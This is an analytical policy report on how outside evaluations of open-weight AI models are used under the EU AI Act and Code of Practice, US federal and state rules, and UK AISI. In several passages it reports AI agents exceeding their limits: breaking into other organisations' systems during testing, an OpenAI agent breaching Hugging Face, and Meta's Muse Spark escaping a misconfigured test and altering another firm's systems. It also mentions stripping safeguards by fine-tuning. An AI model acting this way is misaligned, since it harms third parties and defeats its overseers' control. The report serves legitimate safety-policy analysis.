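The provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also has to give information to companies that build products on the model. Article 53(2) of the Act lifts both duties for a model released under a free and open-source licence, if the provider also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider of such a model also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. Every provider still needs a policy on copyright and a public summary of the training content.

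Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, an open-weight model does not qualify as free and open-source for this purpose if its licence allows only research or requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Models under the new licences that make large companies negotiate their own agreements would therefore probably not qualify.

The documentation relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights and architecture gives outsiders some of the information that the documentation would have contained, which is a reason to require less of it, but publication does not limit the harm that a very capable model could do. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release.

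The Act presumes systemic risk when a provider has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations for each parameter in use and each token of text. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

which is just over the limit. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold, and urged the Commission to update it.

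The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include evaluations of its capabilities. An outside evaluation could therefore help end an open-weight model's exemptions, even if the provider had never reported the model as a systemic risk.

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but does not require outsiders to do it. The recitals mention internal and independent external testing as alternatives, while the Code is more demanding about external testing.

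### Access after release and evaluation before it

The Code has two easily confused provisions numbered 3.5. Measure 3.5 covers evaluators' access to a model once it is on the market, while Appendix 3.5 covers outside evaluation as part of the full risk assessment, which a provider must complete before release.

| | Measure 3.5 | Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Give enough independent evaluators free access | Ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model |
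| When | While the model is on the market | In the full assessment, which comes before release and sometimes again later |
| Versions of the model | The most capable one on the market, with its written reasoning, and the one with the fewest safeguards | Whatever the evaluation needs, including the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Other support | Not specified | Information, computing power, engineering help and enough time, usually at least 20 business days |
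| Exceptions | A "similarly safe or safer" model | A "similarly safe or safer" model, or no qualified evaluator found |
| Can publishing the weights satisfy it? | Mostly | No |

Under Measure 3.5, a provider may give access through an interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting the public download the parameters, "as appropriate". A provider that lets the public download them has therefore done most of what the measure requires. But a download may not be "adequate" access to a model with a trillion parameters, because few university groups could afford to run it. The Chapter leaves room to argue that the provider of such a model should also offer evaluators a free interface.

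Publishing a model's weights cannot satisfy Appendix 3.5, mainly because it happens too late. The Act's recitals list direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. The provider should have finished the assessment, including the outside evaluators' part in it, before the public can download the model.

The provider must also make sure that an evaluation happens, which making the model available for download does not guarantee. Outside testers have concentrated on cyberattacks, so a provider that only published its model might never receive a serious biological evaluation. Downloaders also lack the internal test results and training information that the provider may have to share under the Appendix. In the Model Report that a signatory sends to the AI Office, the provider has to explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to go ahead, and an evaluation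 done after the release is too late to influence that decision.

Some providers first offer a model through an interface and publish its weights weeks later. If EU customers can use the model through the interface, it is already on the market, so the provider has to complete the full assessment before offering that access. Publishing the weights changes what people can do with the model, and the Code lists a material change of this kind as a possible reason for updating the Model Report. The provider would be prudent to finish the update before publishing the weights, although it is debatable whether the Code strictly requires this when the weights are unchanged.

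The Chapter also affects what the evaluators test. They must be able to draw out the model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could, and the Code mentions further training as one method. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model. A provider of an open-weight model probably cannot meet these requirements without testing modified versions.

### Does a download include the version with the fewest safeguards?

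Measure 3.5 entitles some evaluators to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". A helpful-only version is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones.

The public download usually still has its trained refusals. If a signatory has also made a version without them, as OpenAI and the Apertus team did for their own tests, it must give that version to some independent evaluators separately, even if it has published the ordinary weights.

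This doesn't oblige the provider to put the version online. The Chapter allows the number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures to differ for each version, so a provider could reserve this one for a few laboratories.

The words "if it exists" suggest that Measure 3.5 doesn't require a provider to make a helpful-only version. If the provider hasn't made one, the released weights may be the version with the fewest safeguards. Some providers also publish a base model, saved before safety training. It has fewer safeguards but often follows instructions poorly, so tests on it may understate what a modified model could do.

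### When can a provider skip outside evaluation?

A provider may release a model without outside evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify using the exception in the Model Report.

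The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model depends on a comparison with a safe reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.

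A reference model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- It was on the market before the Chapter appeared in July 2025, or its provider has completed a full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
- The provider making the comparison knows enough about it.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

DeepSeek's R1 was on the market in January 2025, so it meets the date condition without a report to the AI Office. A rival that wanted to use R1 as a reference would still need all the information necessary for a full assessment, and downloading the model provides only part of it. Providers will probably compare new models with their own earlier ones, since under the Chapter they are presumed to know enough about those.

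### Who counts as independent and qualified?

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches its conclusions. Contract terms and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy must protect that freedom.

The definition does not rule out payment from a provider. A laboratory that earns 3% of its income from the provider could plausibly count as financially independent, but one that earns 80% would be hard to describe that way. The Code sets no threshold, so cases in between are uncertain.

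A competitor could also meet the definition, at least on a literal reading. Anthropic does not depend on Z.ai, but it has a commercial interest in the results of its tests on GLM-5.3. The definition mainly excludes evaluators who are too close to the provider. Only the required conflict-of-interest policy might address those who would gain from a bad result.

To qualify for work under Appendix 3.5, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it receives. The Chapter gives examples of relevant qualifications for evaluation teams in general: a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and respected evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. These are not requirements, so a skilled hacker without a degree could still qualify.

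The Commission applies a broader test of independence to experts who evaluate models on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert. A laboratory that worked for OpenAI last spring might count as independent under the Code when it tests a Mistral model, but face questions if the Commission wanted to appoint it for the same job.

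The AI Office is still building its pool of evaluators. The regulation lets the European Commission invite experts to apply, keep a standing list of them, use ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models. Each call for applicants sets the technical qualifications, so there is no general EU licence or certificate for evaluators. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

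### How can an uninvited finding count?

Signatories must monitor their models after release. The Chapter's examples of how to do this include community evaluations, public leaderboards, public forums and support for independent research. It does not limit relevant information to results from evaluators the provider chose.

Findings from official bodies have a clearer status. When a signatory identifies a model's risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, and initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code's example of such an initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies such as UK AISI. A university's paper has no such status, but a provider that ignored a sound one would find it hard to argue that its monitoring was appropriate.

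Outside results can also support or undermine the provider's own tests. The Code requires these tests to be reproducible, and successful reproduction by independent third parties is one way to show that they are. Open weights make such checks much easier. If another laboratory gets a different result, the provider should be able to explain why.

The provider must update its Model Report if a finding gives reasonable grounds to believe the provider's case for acceptable risk is "materially undermined". Possible grounds include serious incidents, better evaluation methods and signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. Similar grounds can end a model's status as a safe reference. The provider then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the skipped parts of that model's assessment.

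Suppose a signatory publishes the weights of a large model in January. In its assessment, it treated the cyber risk as acceptable only if the model would complete a certain simulated attack in at most 20% of attempts. Neither the signatory nor its outside evaluator saw any success in ten attempts. In February the signatory publishes a smaller model and skips outside evaluation by using the large model as a safe reference.

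In March a university group downloads the large model and gives it better tools, and the model completes the attack in four of ten attempts. The provider learns of this through its monitoring. The result is worrying but not decisive, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least four times in ten about 12% of the time. In April another laboratory repeats the test with the same weights and tools and gets five successes in ten. The combined result is nine successes in 20 attempts. At a true rate of 20%, nine or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

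The provider now has reasonable grounds to think that its assessment was wrong. It must repeat the affected parts and update the Model Report within a reasonable time, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval. Outside evaluators should take part in the new assessment too, and the university group could be one of them if it is qualified and the provider appoints it.

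The large model also stops being a safe reference in April, so the provider has until October to find another reference or complete the full assessment of the small model. By then, the small model's weights will have been public for eight months. If the provider concludes that either model poses an unacceptable risk, it can do little more than stop distributing that model and warn the companies that host it.

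The university group has no power to start any of these steps. The provider decides first whether the grounds are reasonable, and it may argue that the group's tools were unrealistic. The AI Office can disagree with the provider.

Under Measure 3.5, providers also may not retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the provider's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks). It is unclear whether this promise covers everyone who downloads the weights or only evaluators selected under the provider's published criteria. A provider could not cut off an evaluator's access to an open-weight model, but it could threaten legal action.

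### From an outside finding to the Commission's own test

An evaluator who gets no response from the provider can go to the Commission. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, any person or organisation can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a suspected breach within its authority. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel, and people who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

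The Scientific Panel can raise the matter more formally by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts, which may include information it has gathered itself, so it could base an alert on an outside evaluation of a downloaded model. The Panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

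An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk under Article 93. An outside finding cannot trigger that power by itself, so its main legal value at this stage is to persuade the Commission to run its own evaluation.

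Under its procedural regulation, the European Commission can demand access to a model's interfaces, source code and weights, and to the computers that host the model. It can also demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to turn off logging that would record the tests.

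The Commission can download an open-weight model like anyone else. It would need to use its formal powers to get anything more, such as source code, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or access to the filters on the provider's hosted service.

### What changed between the draft and the adopted regulation

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute responded in April with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It welcomed the broad access powers but asked for stricter rules on experts and more openness about results. According to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission adopted the final text on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August.

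| Request in April 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Included |
| The Commission can dismiss experts who lose their independence | Included, if there is serious doubt |
| Experts may not join a provider for 12 months afterwards | Not included |
| The length of an evaluation should fit the model's complexity and risk | Not included |
| Access must cover versions without safeguards | Not named, but the Commission can demand the same access as employees |
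| The Commission must publish summaries of its findings | Not included |
| Outside researchers can formally submit evidence during proceedings | Not included |

Uuk compared the Commission's review of experts' contracts from the previous 12 months with stricter practice elsewhere in the EU. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. But few people can test advanced models, and many of them have worked for providers. The Institute therefore proposed having no restrictions on past ties until August 2028 and stricter ones after that.

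The Commission has no duty to publish its findings, so if it tested an open-weight model, it could keep the results confidential and outsiders would be unable to check them. CAISI and UK AISI usually publish their main results, which lets other laboratories try to repeat them.

The regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach, the Commission can, for example, stop a provider from placing a model on the market. For an open-weight model, this works best before the weights are published. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Once weights are public, a recall could only limit new downloads.

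### Which open-weight providers signed the Code?

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included several companies that publish some of their models' weights, among them Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. xAI, which has published the weights of older Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. Providers can join at any time, so the list may have changed since.

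The Code's rules on outside evaluation therefore did not bind the companies behind most of the leading open-weight models at that point. The AI Act still applies to these companies if they place their models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider that has not signed the Code must show in another way that it meets its duties. It could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55, since the Act does not expressly require an outside evaluator. The Commission could reject that argument in a particular case. It can also use its Article 92 powers whether or not a provider has signed.

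### What has the Commission enforced since August 2026?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million.

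The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they take outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitor the use of their models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These may include companies that publish open weights, because the open-source exemption does not cover copyright duties.

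In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had judged the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk notes that by late November the Commission had asked for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

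*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

Neither case is about published weights, and no enforcement case over an open-weight model appears to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence about the Commission's priorities, since it has not named every company it questioned and has had its powers for only four months. It also has few staff for the work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter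 had wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100.

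## How do the United States and the United Kingdom use outside evaluations?

CAISI and UK AISI test models and publish results. Unlike the European Commission, they cannot fine a provider or stop a release, so any further step depends on others, such as a government buyer, a legislator or the provider itself.

### CAISI's job and its resources

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US institute's duties. The institute signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses "adversary" systems for hidden behaviour and foreign influence, and tracks their adoption. The list does not include the power to license models. The institute must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it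 has a duty to promote American interests as well as evaluate Chinese models.

CAISI had a new name, CAISSI, by October 2026. President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." Most of the institute's evaluations still carry the old name.

The institute is small, and its leadership is unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry,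 though no altered finding is publicly known. Others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money.

The Associated Press also reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The claim that publication has stopped is too broad for open-weight models. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, whose weights were released at the end of August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027. The institute may have stopped publishing mainly on American models. If so, the public can read government test results for Chinese open-weight models but not for their American closed-weight competitors.

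### What the findings have been used for

The US and UK institutes' reports have been most useful as public warnings, which require no legal power. For example, their joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave companies a few days' warning before the planned release of the model's weights.

Evaluation results have more force in procurement, because a government can refuse to buy a model. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under it, CAISI supports evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. NIST's summary of the agreement mentions no pass mark, so a poor result might exclude a model or only inform the buyer's decision. The agreement does not affect private companies.

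The link between CAISI's evaluations and export policy is much weaker. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). No public evidence connects this directive to a CAISI finding. Some officials also suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models, but in retaliation for alleged "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. CAISI's capability tests are poor evidence of distillation, since a model can be good at cyberattacks whether or not its provider trained it that way.

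Export controls also work poorly on published weights. Khawam argues that they can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. By December 2026, UK AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in its simulated networks. The US government had cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 with one letter to one company, but it could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights that way.

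Officials have also used the results to make claims about national standing. For example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence of American leadership. This use is partly intended, since CAISI's duties include assessing international competition. But comparing countries is of little help to someone defending a hospital's network, because a model months behind the best American one can still break in.

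### The 2024 plan to collect evidence and act on it

In a 2024 report, NTIA, which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence to restrict open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks of open weights substantially outweighed the added benefits.

For each risk, NTIA wanted the government to keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. For example, the indicator could be a model's success rate in a simulated attack on a company network, the threshold could be 50%, and the response could be mandatory testing of later models before release. Kimi K3, with one success in ten attempts, would have fallen well below that threshold. Officials and providers would have known beforehand what result would lead to action.

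NTIA also wanted criteria for which models to test before their weights were published, with the results made public where possible. The strongest responses it considered were requiring licenses, banning the publication of certain weights, and ordering hosting platforms not to offer them. It noted that such restrictions would burden the open-weight ecosystem and would need significant evidence of risk. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

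The government carried out only part of this plan. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the NTIA report, but CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have since supplied much of the evidence NTIA asked for. The government does not seem to have published thresholds for acting on that evidence. A CAISI report can therefore show that a model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but not whether it has reached a level at which the government would act.

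### The federal review of 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came closer to setting a threshold. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

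The review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It measures only cyber abilities, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge but modest hacking skills would not qualify. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified. The order does not mention open weights, and it gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

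Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and an official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to companies the next day but did not publish it.

News outlets then reported that the framework left out open-weight models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report whose sources said Chinese open-weight models were exempt too. All these sources were anonymous and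 may have attended the same meeting, so the reports are not fully independent. But they agree on the exemption, which very probably existed in early August.

### Why leave out open-weight models?

The White House has published no explanation, but reporting suggests several reasons. Open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, which were the framework's main target. The administration also wanted to support American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference that these models had an enormous role to play, and that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed. Twenty-five companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive wanted mandatory reviews of both open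 and closed models.

A Chinese company is also unlikely to give the National Security Agency an unreleased model, and the government can download the weights later anyway. These are fair practical reasons not to rely on a voluntary review of Chinese models, but they don't justify exempting American developers of open-weight models. Testing a model after release is also too late to change what the developer publishes.

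Supporters of open models can also point out that the models help defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. Both points count against banning open models, but not against testing them before release.

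### MacCarthy's objection

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes that distinction central to his criticism. He says Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

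His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, but MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 would need. The risk of an agent attacking a website by mistake does not depend on who holds the weights, and Meta could still correct version 1.2 before publishing it.

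MacCarthy is less convincing about deliberate misuse. Critics say safety rules for open models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through further training or distillation. But a closed-weight provider can limit who trains its model and cut off abusers, while an open-weight provider cannot. The better reply is that reviews should also test modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

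MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail their assessment. He accepts that some people would still obtain them, but argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would keep the models from most ordinary users. The ban would probably work better against a trillion-parameter model, which few people can run at home, than against a small one. It would do little about companies and servers abroad, so he proposes cooperating with China on those. He thinks the exemption weakens the American position in such talks, since the United States could otherwise make safety review a condition of access to its market.

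### Where the review stood in December 2026

The exemption for open-weight models may not have lasted. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that these models might have to undergo review later if their abilities increased sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the review. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the next day. Outside tests of that model, and later of Kimi K3.1 Pro, weakened the argument that open models were too far behind to matter.

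No public document shows whether the change took place. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication in September, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The administration declined to produce key documents after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A small American company planning to publish a powerful model in early December therefore could not look up whether the government expected to see it before release.

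The administration has meanwhile relied more on companies' promises. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The president asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

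### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government by making some safety duties compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are open-weight developers covered? | Yes, if they meet the thresholds | Apparently, on similar terms | Apparently, on similar terms |
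| Outside evaluators | Large developers must disclose how they use them | No compulsory audit | Annual independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| Uncommissioned findings | No formal role, but possible evidence | No clear formal role | No clear formal role |

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so it still covers developers that publish their weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, though they may report that they used none.

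Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These will presumably be commissioned evaluations, in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

These laws give no such role to uncommissioned findings, but one could still matter in California, where SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer announced that its open-weight model could not attack a company network, and a university then showed that the downloaded model could, the state's attorney general could use the test as evidence. The developer would have a defence if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Members of the public can also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a worrying test score alone would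 rarely qualify because most kinds of incident involve actual harm.

The revenue threshold can exclude developers of highly capable models, such as Z.ai. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI put the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold for large developers. Yet NIST identified Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Alibaba is far above the threshold because of its other businesses, regardless of how capable its models are.

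If Z.ai used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, SB 53 would still require a basic transparency report, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Many open-weight models probably also fall below the computing threshold, since it is ten times the EU's. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 330 trillion tokens of training text to reach it.

Revenue is an especially poor guide to how widely an open-weight model is used, although it is easy to check and legislators had good reasons to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models without paying the developers, so a provider can have millions of indirect users and little income.

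### The House chairmen's report

Those two companies also appear in the report on Chinese open-weight models that the Republican chairs of two House committees published in November 2026. Its evidence of adoption comes from businesses' own answers and internal records. It draws on two outside evaluations of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, one by an American developer and one by NIST, as evidence of the models' dangers.

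The House chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

The company records are good evidence that American businesses now depend on these models, because the businesses had little reason to exaggerate. The cyber evaluations are also credible, since several organisations reached similar results, but they support the recommendations only weakly. They measure what a criminal could do with GLM-5.3, and a rule for federal contractors would not affect criminals. They also do not show that a Qwen model answering Airbnb's guests is unsafe. Tests for hidden backdoors or for resistance to agent hijacking would be more relevant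 to that question, and GLM-5.2 did well against the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried.

### What can a UK AISI result trigger?

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it powers over AI providers. It cannot demand an unreleased model, order a provider to repeat a test or require a hosting company to remove weights. Its December finding on Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore created no legal duty for Moonshot in the United Kingdom.

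Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre can still use the finding when they advise organisations on their defences, and public bodies can consider it when they choose a model. Existing regulators can use it as evidence within their own fields. For example, if a company let a model handle customers' records despite a published warning about the model's security, the Information Commissioner could ask whether the company had protected the data properly. The case would be against the company, and the model's provider would probably not be involved.

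UK AISI has more informal influence over providers of closed-weight models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can act on a private report for all their users. Once an open-weight model has been released, UK AISI's most useful option is to publish its findings, because the people who most need the warning are those who run the model or must defend against it.

A UK AISI finding has a clearer legal status in the European Union than in the United Kingdom, because signatories of the EU's Code of Practice may have to take it into account. Moonshot was not on the published list of signatories, but the AI Office could still use a UK AISI finding as a reason to examine Moonshot's model.

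## Should regulators credit outside evaluations, and on what conditions?

A regulator can use an outside result as a reason to investigate a model, as evidence when it assesses the model's risk, or as a substitute for a test the provider would otherwise have to run. These uses call for different amounts of proof because a mistake does more harm in some than in others. If a university wrongly reports that a downloaded model can break into a simulated company network, a regulator that investigates wastes some staff time. If the university wrongly reports that the model has no dangerous biological knowledge, and the provider skips its own test as a result, the public has a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw.

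To justify an investigation, a report only has to be precise enough to check. The regulator can download the same weights and repeat the attack it describes, so it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the report. Under EU rules, outside results can already prompt an investigation or reopen an assessment, but the provider remains responsible for assessing the model.

### Does openness reduce risk?

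The usual argument for credit is that openness allows scrutiny, that scrutiny finds faults, and that finding them reduces risk. If all of this were true, a regulator could reasonably ask less of a provider that publishes its weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a developer's defence of its own releases, makes part of this case, arguing that open weights let many people work on safety and let outsiders inspect the choices made in training. The company does not, however, consider it safe to release weights indiscriminately.

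Open weights permit outside scrutiny. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed that independent testers concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular partly because nobody could close a researcher's account for testing a downloaded copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The researchers drew on their own experience and informal discussions, which left out people deterred entirely by the risk of suspension, so they may understate the problem. Downloading a model does not remove every legal obstacle. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

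Outside evaluations find faults only in the areas that evaluators choose to test. Outsiders have discovered that safeguards can be weaker in languages with little training data, but they have tested open-weight models thoroughly for cyberattacks and hardly at all for help with biological weapons. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who fear repercussions tend to choose less dangerous problems to study. Researchers who download a model don't have to fear losing an account, but they still can't be sure what they may safely publish.

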